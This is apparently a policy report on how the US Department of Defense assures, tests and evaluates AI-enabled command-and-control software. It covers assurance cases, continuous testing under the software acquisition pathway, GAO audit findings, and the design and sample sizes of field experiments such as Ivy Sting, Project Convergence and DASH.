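A program office that has already decided to field an agent can choose a claim for its assurance case to fit the existing evidence and leave out the trials that went badly. Narrow claims make this easier, because nearly every system works under some conditions. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them create "the appearance of assurance". A long assurance case may even do harm if it leads a commander to stop asking questions.

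The history of command software supports the objection. The Army started the 2016 test of IBCS without meeting its written reliability condition for doing so. The Air Force let Kessel Run's Block 20 enter its execution phase without the approved test strategy that DOD's rules required. An expiry date could also be ignored, especially in wartime. By September 2026 Maven had replaced several older systems, so a headquarters whose evidence had expired might have nothing to go back to, and its commander would almost certainly keep using the software.

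The argument for assurance cases is that they make this behaviour easier to catch. A claim that 95 per cent of recommendations are correct under stated jamming conditions can be proved wrong, whereas DOD's promise of rigorous testing can't, because it commits nobody to a result. A reviewer who has never seen the code can ask why the crews in the trials were all volunteers, or why nobody tested the agent after the radar's last update. The written record also lets a later investigator see what officials knew when they approved the system.

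This reply holds only if officials set the claim and its thresholds before the tests, so that nobody can fit them to the results. The case must also include evidence against the system. For NGC2, that would have meant including Gabriele Chiulli's memo about access controls alongside the developers' account of their repairs. Someone outside the program must be able to reject the argument. The expiry condition needs a working fallback, and ideally the software should enforce the condition, for instance by going back to showing tracks without recommendations. The record of decisions is a good check on whether these conditions are met. If a dozen cases in a row end in full approval, with no agent refused or restricted to a smaller role, the cases are probably a formality.

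Even an honest assurance case doesn't settle whether to field a system. Richard and colleagues separate the evidence about a system from the judgement that it is good enough, which also depends on cost, urgency and the alternatives. If crews choose the right weapon 80 per cent of the time without help, their commander could reasonably accept an agent that does so 90 per cent of the time, even if the case had claimed 95 per cent. The case should then include the 90 per cent figure, the reason for accepting it and the name of the officer who did.

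## Can continuous testing replace a single acceptance test?

An assurance case whose evidence expires needs new evidence regularly, which one operational test cannot provide. DOD's main way to produce that evidence is the software acquisition pathway, in which a program tests, releases and revises its software in short cycles for as long as people use it. The pathway can replace much of the old acceptance test. It is weakest on trials that can't be automated and that need crews, real radios and an evaluator from outside the program.

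### One release, from request to review

The pathway has two phases. In the planning phase, a program writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, it builds and delivers software in repeated cycles. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, describe the planning phase as a move from static requirements towards a user-centred approach.

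The table traces a hypothetical software release for the air base. The release adds a function that copies the track number and position into the firing order, so the battle manager no longer types them.

| Step | Who decides | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | The sponsor, the command that represents the users | Complaints about retyping, and timings of the present method |
| Test strategy | The program's decision authority, and DOT&E if it oversees the program | A plan that ties each function to a test |
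| Minimum viable product | The sponsor and the program manager | A working version for one radar and one battery |
| Automated regression and security tests | The development team | Pass or fail for each stored test |
| User trial | Whoever the user agreement names | Crews' times, errors and comments |
| Authority to operate | A security official | Scan results and known weaknesses |
| Fielding | Whoever the user agreement names | The results of the earlier steps |
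| Monitoring | The program office and security staff | Logs and fault reports |
| Value assessment | The sponsor and the users | A comparison with the old method |

The user agreement in the table commits the sponsor and the program manager to keeping users involved. According to GAO, it assigns the authority to decide which capabilities the users need, whether they accept a release and when that release is ready for operations. Without one, those decisions tend to fall to the program manager, who must also meet a schedule.

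Problems can start with a statement of need that is too vague to test. "Speed up firing orders" sets no measurable standard, whereas "a correct order reaches the battery within 20 seconds of the choice of weapon" sets one for every later step.

DOD expects the test strategy to cover effectiveness, suitability, interoperability and survivability, as well as technical performance, throughout the software's life. The lack of an approved strategy may not delay release, though, since Kessel Run's Block 20 reached crews without one.

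Testing a minimum viable product with one radar and one battery can't show whether orders will reach the right battery when six are connected. Testers need to record such gaps, or officials may treat approval of the first version as covering all six batteries.

Suppose the release contains a fault. When the radio link drops and reconnects, the software sometimes sends the last stored position instead of the current one. In quiet conditions, this makes one order in 500 wrong.

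The automated tests could catch it, since one of the 5,000 stored tests interrupts the link. But large test suites also produce false alarms. If each test fails without a real fault once in 1,000 runs, the team sees about five false failures a night and a clean run less than 1 per cent of the time. Many teams rerun whatever failed and accept any pass. If the real fault appears in half the runs of its test, that test will pass at least one of three attempts seven times in eight.

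The user trial is unlikely to do better, because crews who send 30 orders in an afternoon have a 6 per cent chance of encountering the fault. They will probably like the new function, since it saves typing.

The program then fields the release at one base first, which is good practice. Crews there send 20 orders a day in training, so a week of monitoring covers 140 orders and has a 24 per cent chance of including a bad one. Reaching a 90 per cent chance would take about 1,150 orders, or eight weeks, and by then a team with weekly releases would have replaced the version several times. Someone also has to notice the fault, because a log that records only that the battery received an order would show the bad one as a success.

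In the last step, the value assessment, the sponsor and users judge whether the software was worth the money. They can do this only if somebody timed the retyping before the release arrived. Otherwise the assessment is just a survey of whether people like the software, and the users of this release would rate it highly.

### Approving a process instead of a version

Before software runs on DOD's networks, a designated official has to accept the security risk, a decision called an authority to operate. For the Army's NGC2 prototype, that official was Gabriele Chiulli, who signed the "very high risk" memo. Traditionally, the official reviews one version in one configuration, and a significant change requires another review. If a review took three months, a team releasing weekly would be 13 versions ahead by the time the official signed.

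Under a continuous authority to operate, such as Kessel Run's, an official approves the team's process, so later releases need no fresh review. The official examines the build tools, the automatic security checks, the staff who monitor the live system and their plan for responding to an attack, and can withdraw the approval if monitoring shows trouble. DOD's instructions, as Lugo and Davis summarise them, require a program to keep assessing its suppliers, development environment and tools, and to run automated security tests continuously. The instructions also make the program manager accountable for cybersecurity and require the program to document the consequences a breach would have.

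This arrangement is better than a three-month queue, which leaves known holes open while repairs wait for approval. But it concentrates risk in the build tools, because an intruder who controls them can put code into every release, and the approved process will then deliver that code to the bases. Independent testers should therefore attack the tools harder than they attack any single release.

The scope of the approval can also gradually widen. A team may get approval for a map application and later use the same process to release software that sends firing orders. A careful official would list the changes that still need a separate decision, such as a first connection to a weapon, a new outside data source or a different AI model.

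### The March 2025 order

GAO describes the order of 6 March 2025, which made the software pathway the preferred route, as covering the software development components of weapon programs. A program can therefore stay on a hardware pathway and move only its software. The XM30, the Army's planned infantry fighting vehicle, does something similar. Its vendors develop the embedded software under the middle tier of acquisition, while the program office runs a parallel effort on the software pathway to add functions.

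"Preferred" leaves managers room to refuse. Still, the choice has consequences for testing, because DOD's test rules differ from one pathway to another.

### GAO's audit of the test rules

In its December 2025 report, GAO compared those rules with four practices it drew from its work on leading companies. Under these practices, testers help shape the acquisition strategy, and testing proceeds in repeated rounds that lead to a minimum viable product. Testers have access to digital twins (virtual copies of a system that update as the real one changes) and digital threads (the linked data that designers, testers and users share over a system's life). Users give feedback throughout, under a written agreement.

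The auditors looked at binding policy and left out guidance, which programs may ignore. The software pathway came out ahead.

| Practice | Software pathway | Major capability pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Testers help to shape the acquisition strategy | In both developmental and operational test policy | In operational test policy only |
| Testing in repeated rounds | Test strategies must plan for it | Required only for cybersecurity |
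| Digital twins and threads | Testers must consider twins in some programs | No such requirement |
| Continuing user feedback | Acquisition policy requires a user agreement | No similar language in test policy |

The design of the software pathway probably explains most of the difference. A program that delivers every few weeks can't build its test strategy around one final event, so the rules had to cover repeated testing. However, the user agreement comes from acquisition policy, and even for software the test rules did not specify how testers should collect user comments over repeated rounds.

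GAO's emphasis on digital twins suits aircraft better than command software. A laboratory can run an exact copy of the software, but it lacks accurate models of everything the software connects to, such as a radar with a poor view or a radio under jamming. Those models belong to other programs, so the question of who controls the connections arises again.

Air Force officials told the auditors that testers rely on acquisition officials to obtain data and models through the contract, and that getting them from the contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Testers typically did not share findings from a test event until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs. Navy operational testers said that some program offices put off talking to them while the offices worked through technical problems.

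The auditors also read the strategies and test plans of eight weapon programs and found no evidence that any had used the four practices in testing. Officials in nearly half the programs said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. GAO's examples are aircraft and an aircraft carrier, so this is good evidence about major weapons but only indirect evidence about command software.

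### Agreement that changes little

DOD accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and rejected one. Twelve of them cover the same few changes, repeated for DOD as a whole and for each of the three military departments. The thirteenth is for the acquisition office to require testers' advice on acquisition strategies.

The count makes DOD's reply look more favorable than it was. The Air Force agreed with all three recommendations made to it but said existing policy already satisfied two of them, including one that GAO had just found unmet. DOD's test offices said they had no authority to require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its policy. The Navy preferred to wait for DOD. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they make nearly everything depend on the thirteenth recommendation.

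The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements, arguing that its policy already tells programs to work with fleet operators and testers to identify mission tasks and measures. GAO replied that such consultation is not an agreement on continuing feedback. GAO's argument is stronger, because a program could satisfy the Navy's wording by meeting with the fleet once and writing down the tasks.

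DOD had a fairer complaint about cost. It asked for an estimate of what the changes would cost and save, and GAO did not provide one. Digital models are expensive, and testers often depend on the programs they test to pay for the models. Managers of a small command program could reasonably ask whether the money would be better spent on more trials with crews.

The rules may have changed since. A November 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense ordered DOD to modernise its test infrastructure, streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. GAO had already sent DOD its draft and did not assess the changes. Modern infrastructure and streamlined requirements could help continuous testing. Less oversight could also speed it up, but would leave program offices to do more of the judging. In the full title of *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, GAO judged that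 the services' related changes to requirements and portfolio management "Risk Missing Goals".

### Whether the pathway covers AI

Lugo and Davis, a defence acquisition professional and a software engineering researcher at Purdue University, asked whether a program office that followed the pathway's rules would know what to do with an AI system. They invented two programs and walked each through the planning phase. One was a targeting aid that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that works out fuel-efficient flight plans. Comparing the two would show whether any vagueness in the rules was a general problem with the pathway or specific to AI.

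They divided the work into five episodes and rated the guidance for each as explicit, partial, or absent. Guidance was explicit if a rule or required document gave a direct instruction, and partial if it was relevant but too general to apply consistently. It was rated absent if there was nothing useful.

| Episode | Rating for the targeting aid | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum standards for where training data came from, how well people labelled it and which version the model used |
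| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific content in the core test instructions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model, code and settings |
| Life after fielding | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining and thresholds for declining performance |
| Human oversight | Partial | Review points at which somebody checks it |

The existing rules were generally adequate for the flight planner in the episodes on data, testing and security. The planner's inputs, such as weather and airspace restrictions, already have owners who keep them up to date, and engineers can trace a release with ordinary version control.

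The traceability gap is the most serious for a command system. If the targeting aid starts to recommend the wrong vehicles and there is no record of which data and model went into the release, the program office may be unable to tell an attack on the code from poisoned training data, or to return with confidence to the last good version. The gap also weakens a continuous authority to operate, because an approved process that tracks only code will miss a change in the model. Without triggers for retraining, program offices also have to decide how much decline is too much, the same unsolved problem they face in setting an expiry date for an assurance case.

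The single "explicit" rating needs some discounting. The core test instructions say little about systems that give varying answers. The useful detail comes from supplementary guidance by CDAO, and Lugo and Davis counted it because they rated all the documents together. GAO, which counted only binding policy, might well have marked testing lower. An office that does not know the CDAO guidance could follow every core instruction and still test its model as if it always gave the same answer. (DOD has since renamed CDAO, so an office would also have to find out whether the guidance still applies.)

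The method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Both programs are invented, one person assigned all the ratings, and the walk-through stops before the execution phase, when releases and faults occur. The list of governing documents, dated November 2025, includes DOD's 2020 test instruction but not the 2024 instruction that replaced its rules on operational testing. The ratings are best read as an experienced buyer's judgement of where a program office would get stuck, not as a measurement of how often offices do.

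Lugo and Davis recommend an AI branch of the pathway and more specific content in the documents that programs already have to write. The second idea is easier to carry out and probably more useful. If the test strategy had to state the retraining threshold, programs would have to address it before anybody fields the model.

### What programs actually do

Better rules matter only if programs use them. GAO's annual assessment of July 2026 found three of DOD's costliest weapon programs on the software pathway, up from none a year earlier. One was the XM30. The other two, a ground system for missile-warning satellites and a GPS receiver program, had used up their five years in the middle tier and needed another pathway. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the March 2025 order changed any program's plans. Another 48 programs used modern software methods on other pathways, where DOD's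 requirements process generally does not incorporate iterative development principles.

These figures understate DOD's overall use of the pathway because GAO's sample includes only very expensive weapons. It leaves out the command programs in this report that use the pathway, such as CBC2 and much of NGC2.

GAO also asked 48 programs about the minimum viable product, and 16 reported that they had, were developing or planned to develop one that met GAO's full definition. According to Bennet (2026) in *GAO Report*, only five of 42 programs had finished one (one of 19 major programs and four of 23 middle-tier programs).

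An upgrade to the F-22 fighter's sensors fell short of a real minimum viable product because pilots who used the first increment could do little to change the second. The program office had fixed the second increment's content before its development began. The office believed that it met the intent of a minimum viable product because it had divided the work into two increments.

The E-7A, which is meant to detect and track aircraft from the air much as AWACS does, comes closer to battle management. Its program defined the minimum viable product as the version that Britain uses plus some American requirements. The program shows the software to users every month and tests it in a simulated environment every quarter. Operators who had trouble identifying the sensor feeds on their displays suggested changes. Users are better than automated tests at finding this sort of fault. DOD then announced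 that it would cancel the aircraft, and Congress barred it from spending money to do so.

Forty-five of the 48 programs collected general user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned a user agreement. Most programs therefore handle feedback informally, with no document that gives users a say in whether a release ships.

GAO's measure of minimum viable products concerns how managers plan the product, so a program without one doesn't necessarily test badly. The security figures are more closely related to testing. Only four of 19 middle-tier programs had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another pathway. Cybersecurity is the one area where DOD already required repeated testing of every program, so a lack of rules can't explain the gap.

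### Business systems without the numbers

Continuous testing should produce measurements that outsiders can inspect. GAO looks for such measurements every year in DOD's large business systems, which handle matters such as pay, supplies and health records. In September 2026 it reported on 18 of these systems, with planned spending of $10.3 billion over three years. Ten used agile software development, which has short cycles and frequent user feedback. According to MeriTalk, eight of those ten did not report or demonstrate the metrics and management tools that DOD requires, including measures of customer satisfaction and development progress.

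| Year of audit | Agile programs | Programs that fell short | How the shortfall was described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 4 | Did not comply |
| 2025 | 11 | 3 | Did not use the required metrics and tools |
| 2026 | 10 | 8 | Did not report or demonstrate using them |

The 2024 figure comes from ExecutiveGov and the 2025 figure from GAO. The jump to eight may be less alarming than it looks because the wording changed. A program that uses the metrics but fails to show them would count against DOD in 2026 and might not have in 2025. With about ten programs a year, two or three answers also change the result a lot. It is safer to conclude that the problem has persisted since 2024, when GAO recommended that DOD make its programs use the metrics and DOD agreed.

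Payroll software doesn't face an enemy and produces plenty of records, so collecting such data on it should be easy. But the 18 systems are 18 years old on average, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs*, and adding modern measurement to old software is harder than building it in. The weapon programs did better, by their own reports. In the July assessment, at least as many of them used each recommended agile metric and tool as the year before. However, a program can track its progress closely without knowing whether the software works in combat.

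### Who writes the tests, and under what conditions

Developers usually write the automated tests for their own software, and the tests mostly run on clean, simulated networks. More tests of the same kind do not fix either problem. If a developer misunderstands what the time field in a message means, the code and the test will contain the same mistake, and the test will pass every time it runs.

A second team of testers helps even when it is less skilled than the first. Suppose a release contains 50 faults and the developers' tests find 45. An outside team that reruns the same tests will find none of the remaining five. A team that writes its own tests, and would catch only 60 per cent of faults, should find three of them, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the developers. Independence therefore matters much more in choosing the tests than in running them.

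Realism matters as much, as the fault in the firing order shows. In quiet training, a tester needed about 1,150 orders for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one stale position. If the fault spoiled one order in ten under jamming, when the link keeps dropping, 22 orders would give the same chance. An operational tester who insists on an afternoon of jamming will learn more than eight weeks of monitoring can show, and will learn it before a crew depends on the result.

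Neither point justifies going back to one large test at the end, which comes too late for cheap repairs and evaluates a version that the team may soon replace. Integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers work together, is meant to keep testers independent without the wait. GAO recommended this approach for all programs. When GAO finished its audit, the Army was drafting a policy to support "continuous operational testing", and DOD's research and engineering office was drafting one that would spread developmental testing over a system's whole life. The Army's testers have already run an event that combined live and virtual equipment at sites across the country.

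Testers who join the team may start to think like the rest of it. After helping to choose the scenarios and seeing faults repaired one by one, they may lose the distance they need to judge that the system as a whole doesn't work. Those who rely on the program for funds and access to data also have reason to stay on good terms with its manager.

Developers and independent testers could sensibly share logs, simulations and test equipment. The independent testers should choose some scenarios that the developers do not see in advance, decide what counts as a failure, and publish their findings without needing the program manager's consent. Developers should still get the results the same day so they can start fixing faults before the report is signed.

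Pooling old trials with new ones would keep the number of crewed trials manageable. Under the earlier assumptions, nine new crewed trials a month, plus a full set of 45 once a year to catch slow decline, would add up to 153 a year instead of 540. The automated tests would run on every release, and independent testers would run the nine monthly trials under the worst conditions they could arrange.

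Even with continuous testing, some releases should wait for a dedicated test, such as the first version that sends an order to a weapon or a new AI model that recommends targets. A fault in either could kill people before monitoring detected it. The law still requires major programs to undergo an initial operational test before full-rate production.

The plan depends on having enough independent testers to attend every month, but DOD has been cutting their numbers. A program office that can't get them will be tempted to run the nine trials itself and have its own staff keep the results.

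## Can field experiments show that a better-connected force fights better?

Continuous testing can show that a command system still works after each update, but not that it helps a division fight better. Officers might receive every track on time and still choose the wrong targets, or the division's radios might reveal the command post's location. To find out whether the software helps, evaluators have to compare how similar forces perform the same mission with and without it.

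The Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense have held more than a dozen large field events with new command software since 2023, but hardly any included such a comparison.

### Following one fire mission

An artillery strike suits this kind of evaluation because it starts with a report and ends with a shell landing. *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes the usual sequence, based on a visit to the 4th Infantry Division. A target arrives from an intelligence database, and a "strike cell" vets it largely by hand. A second staff, which manages the airspace, picks the type of weapon. If it picks artillery, a third staff chooses the unit with the best position and the most rounds, and a fourth works out the firing data for the gun crew.

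Evaluators could record five things on each run.

| Measure | How to record it | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | System logs, from first report to the order to fire | Delay between staffs |
| Correct target assignments | A panel that doesn't know which software the crew used judges each choice | Fast but poor choices |
| Errors | Counts of wrong positions, duplicate missions and friendly units marked as targets | Time saved by skipping checks |
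| Performance under jamming | The same three measures with the links cut or crowded | Software that helps only on a good network |
| Mission result | Enemy guns hit before they move, and friendly command posts that the enemy finds | Faster decisions that do not change the fight |

The last row comes closest to what commanders want to know, but it is also the noisiest measure because weather, terrain and luck all affect it. The first four rows help explain why the result changed.

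### Experiments, demonstrations and tests

A demonstration, such as firing one howitzer with new software, shows that something can work under conditions the organisers chose. In an experiment, evaluators change one condition to see what difference it makes, for example by timing the same crews with the old and new software. In a test, they compare a specific version with a standard that officials set beforehand, such as nine correct orders in ten within five minutes.

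*Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an Army howitzer used Marine Corps data to fire at a target the Marines had supplied. The services have found this sort of exchange very hard, so the demonstration was valuable for showing that it was possible, though one success doesn't show how often it would work.

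Officials and reporters use "experiment," "demonstration" and "test" loosely. Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's July 2026 event in the California desert, is called an experiment in the headline of Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2, Details Successes, Challenges From Largest Experiment* and a demonstration in its first sentence. GAO lists it as a testing event. Three months beforehand, a division press release by Jackson (2026), *4ID Forges the Future of War*, promised that soldiers would "showcase their success" there.

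The label would matter less if the Army had said what result would count as failure. At the division's first trial, in September 2025, Major General Patrick Ellis told reporters that no single criterion separated success from failure. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but much more depended on the July event. Munoz's *US Army eyes Project Convergence for major NGC2 milestone* reports that on 22 June, before the event, the Army announced that the event would allow it to move from prototyping to large-scale delivery. Five weeks after that announcement, the Army declared itself ready to do so.

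General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, told reporters that the Army would "walk away" from equipment that fell short of its makers' claims, according to DefenseScoop's *Ready, but not done* (2026). Officials said redundant applications and poor hardware might not reach other units. The event could therefore affect which parts of NGC2 the Army buys, but it was much less likely to affect whether the Army buys the system at all.

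### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) bring new data tools into working headquarters. CDAO runs one about every three months, usually on live data and operational networks. In its 2025 audit, GAO counted twelve experiments and described three aims: sharing data among the combatant commands, finding and striking targets across the services, and exchanging data with allies.

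DefenseScoop reported that in the summer of 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered CDAO to deliver a minimum viable capability for CJADC2 through GIDE by the end of the year. CDAO held four events that year, the first to involve all the combatant commands, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024). The last ran for two weeks in December. In February 2024, Hicks said the capability was "real and ready now" and "low latency and extremely reliable".

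The announcement is weak evidence that commanders were fighting better. CDAO had to deliver the capability by a deadline, and it also ran the events that established whether it had done so. Hicks could have given figures for latency and reliability, which are easy to measure, but officials kept most details private on security grounds. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, told Breaking Defense (2024) that to reach the goal, "we essentially went with what we had for the most part". That was a sensible way to meet the deadline, but it suggests that the announcement marked the assembly of existing tools more than a tested improvement. DefenseScoop's *Experiments enabled a CJADC2 minimum viable capability* also quoted a senior CDAO official who said that legislative and other hurdles still prevented widespread use.

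GIDE's main strength is its realism, since live data in a real headquarters test a tool harder than a laboratory does. But each event concentrates on a different mission or region, which makes results difficult to compare. If staff found targets faster in the ninth event than in the eighth, the software might have improved or the targets might have been easier to find.

### Project Convergence and the division trials

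Planners for Project Convergence, the Army's yearly field event, identify gaps in what the Army can do. A general approves the list of gaps each year, and a board of three-star officers from several services picks technologies to try that might fill them. More than 200 smaller experiments a year feed into the event, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*.

Connecting to NGC2 became a basic requirement for entry to the 2026 event. An official said the Army's first question about a new sensor is whether it can exchange data with the system. The requirement is good engineering discipline, but it meant that nearly everything the Army tried was connected to NGC2. The 4th Infantry Division was also to fight with NGC2 "instead of legacy command and control systems", according to the U.S. Army's *It’s about lethal formations*, so the division had no comparison group.

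The Army collected a lot of data on its NGC2 network. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how more than 100 specialists simulated neighbouring divisions and additional enemy forces around the live exercise, to load the network with the message traffic of a larger war. Another 100 or more assessors recorded figures and comments in the field. Analysts then used this data to judge how technically ready each product was. A product can be technically ready without helping a force win, so that judgement answers only part of the question.

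Before Ivy Mass, a division exercise, the Army held five smaller trials called Ivy Sting instead of the monthly series it had planned. Ivy Mass had sensible goals, including a shorter average time from detection to decision and better availability of important systems under attack. The official account, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), gives no result for either of these.

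Anduril reported that at the fourth Ivy Sting the system took in more than 70 data feeds, up from 14 at the previous trial, and 20 types of sensor, up from 12. Counts of connections like these don't show whether officers choose targets better, and the extra feeds might even make an important report harder to notice.

Two trials came closer to a comparison. At the first Ivy Sting, the division hit one target with the old fire-control software, which dates from 1995, and one with its replacement. During the dry runs, the old software needed more than two hours of troubleshooting because of a fault in how it counts days. The new software was online before the soldiers had finished digging in the gun. That difference is large enough to take seriously even from one day, but if the date fault occurs only occasionally, the usual gap is much smaller.

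The other was at Project Convergence in 2025, when an armoured battalion with an early version of NGC2 fought an opposing force that used traditional communications. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who leads the Army's development team for the system, told Army Times (2025) that the battalion had "a decisive advantage". When the organisers took the new tools away, the two sides were roughly equal.

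This is the best public evidence that NGC2 improves a unit's fighting, because the same battalion faced the same enemy with and without it. However, Kaloostian gave no figures, and the order of the two phases makes the result harder to interpret. By the second phase, the opposing force had seen how the battalion fought, and the battalion had just lost equipment it had prepared to use. But the battalion also knew the ground better, which should have helped it. Repeating the trial with another battalion that started on the old equipment would have separated these effects from NGC2's.

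### How many runs a fair comparison needs

Here is an invented example. A headquarters using old software takes 20 minutes on average to decide on a target, and evaluators want to know whether new software cuts this to 14. The times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes, so about two-thirds of runs fall within 8 minutes of the average. The evaluators accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real six-minute gain. The number of runs for each group is

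n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 6² ≈ 28

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The evaluators therefore need 56 runs in total, and an exact calculation for small samples adds one or two runs per group.

If the five Ivy Stings, Ivy Mass and the July event had each supplied one run with the old software and one with the new, the evaluators would have had only about one chance in four of detecting the gain. They could have reliably detected only a fall of about 12 minutes or more. Collecting 28 such pairs would take seven years at GIDE's pace of four events a year. With a single run of each, as at the first Ivy Sting, the recorded times of two equally fast systems would differ by six minutes or more in about 60 per cent of such comparisons.

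A ten-day exercise with six timed missions a day would supply 60 runs, but runs by one crew tend to be similar because a quick crew is quick every time. Suppose each crew does ten runs with only one kind of software, and the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.3. Each group then needs about 104 runs instead of 28 (28 × (1 + 9 × 0.3)), which takes 11 crews.

A crossover design, in which every crew uses both kinds of software, needs fewer runs. Evaluators compare each crew with itself, so differences between crews affect the result less. If a crew's two runs are correlated at 0.5, about 14 crews doing two runs each would be enough, which halves the total to 28 runs.

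When each crew tests both systems, half the crews have to start with the old software and half with the new, because people improve with practice. If the new software saves six minutes and practice makes everyone three minutes faster on the second run, a trial in which all the crews start with the old software will show a gain of nine minutes. Splitting the order cancels this error. It works only while crews are still competent with both systems, and keeping them competent will get harder as the Army retires the old ones.

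Repeating the same scenario also helps, because much of the variation comes from differences between missions. If standard scenarios reduced the standard deviation from 8 minutes to 5, each group would need 11 runs. Evaluators would have to write several versions of equal difficulty, or crews would remember where the enemy was.

Simulation makes the runs practical. Staff in a command post follow the battle through screens and radios, so evaluators can simulate one and repeat it several times a day without moving any tanks. The simulators at the July event already did something similar on a large scale. The Army could therefore collect most of its data in command posts with simulated battles, and use the few live events to check whether heat, dust, fatigue and a thinking enemy change the result.

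Evaluators need much larger samples to compare error rates than to compare times. Detecting a fall in wrong target assignments from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, with the same risks, takes about 435 assignments per group. With 20 targets in each run, that is 22 runs per group if the errors are independent.

As in the cruise missile example, decisions may be faster on average but still too slow. Officials at the first Ivy Sting said the war in Ukraine had shown that forces must move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. If enemy guns also leave after eight minutes, more than three-quarters of decisions in the invented example would still come too late with the new software.

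### Engineers on site and friendly networks

Company engineers worked beside the soldiers throughout the division's trials. One of the division's operations officers said this cut the time needed for updates and repairs, and The Washington Times (2025) described companies adjusting the system in the field in response to soldiers' comments. This support is one of the best things about the Army's approach to development, but it is a serious problem for evaluation because ordinary units won't have it. The Army could reserve the last few days of each event for evaluation, send the engineers away and stop changing the software.

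The networks in these experiments have also worked better than they would against a capable enemy, although the Army has made conditions harsher over time. Officials described the first Ivy Sting as a validation of the system and said they were not trying to stress it. By Ivy Mass, a team was attacking the division with jamming and cyber intrusions. Borgeson reports that in July the Army was still developing ways to simulate badly degraded networks, and that the head of simulation hoped to have a better model by the next experiment. The simulators could reproduce a crowded network more easily than a failing one. This limits the comparison because separate old systems might hold up better than a shared data layer when the network fails intermittently.

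Most of the published results come from the Army or its contractors. A DefenseScoop reporter who spent four days at the July event and spoke with dozens of soldiers, officials and company staff gave a more mixed account. Soldiers at the front found real-time location tracking and some AI applications useful, but they also described fairly frequent connection problems and applications that lacked data they needed. Evaluators can't establish from interviews whether the benefits outweighed the faults, but interviews help them decide what to measure.

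### Planning aids against human crews

The clearest public comparisons of command software come from three experiments the Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They tested individual decisions instead of whole battles, which made it practical to give people and software the same problems.

In the second, crews had to choose weapons for targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that crews with software competed against crews without it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more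 than a crew could read, so the number of options is a poor measure of how much the software helps.

In the third experiment, people and software drew up full courses of action, such as plans to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

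Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' usual training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also used unclassified substitutes for their normal data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. However, the software had not seen the scenario before either, and people and software received the same 20 pages of briefing. The result is good evidence that software handles many unfamiliar documents better than people do under time pressure, but much weaker evidence about how it compares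 with an experienced crew doing its usual job.

Comparing the best tool with the average human crew also makes the software look better than it is. Seven teams took part, six of them from companies. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with 80 per cent of their plans viable, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would still average about 90 per cent, through luck alone. The Air Force could remove this advantage by testing the winning tool again on new problems. Henley also doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

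The time saved may look smaller in a real headquarters, because writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps into which Ohlund's team divides planning. If all 13 steps took three hours, saving 18 minutes on that one would shorten the process by 10 per cent. Someone must also check the output, so a fair test would time the work until a person had corrected and approved the plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

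### Evidence from real operations

Real operations avoid the artificial conditions of an exercise, but they rarely include a comparison. For example, U.S. Central Command credited tools from a GIDE event with a tenfold increase in targets. The number of targets also depends on how many surveillance aircraft are flying, how active the enemy is and how strictly officers apply the rules for striking, and any of these may have changed along with the software.

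The XVIII Airborne Corps runs its own experiments, called Scarlet Dragon, every three months. Its officials told GAO that they made 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment and improved "software efficiency" by 600 per cent. GAO's account does not define efficiency. With a new version about every five days, it would also be hard to attribute a gain to any one change.

The claim that software removed a step from planning is more convincing than a claim of a tenfold gain with many possible causes, because it is easier to verify. Central Command's planners used to collect logistics information separately and combine it with the operational plan in documents and slides. After CDAO connected the two data systems, a planner could see at once whether a proposed plan would run short of supplies. Several commands adopted the tool, but this doesn't prove that the plans got better.

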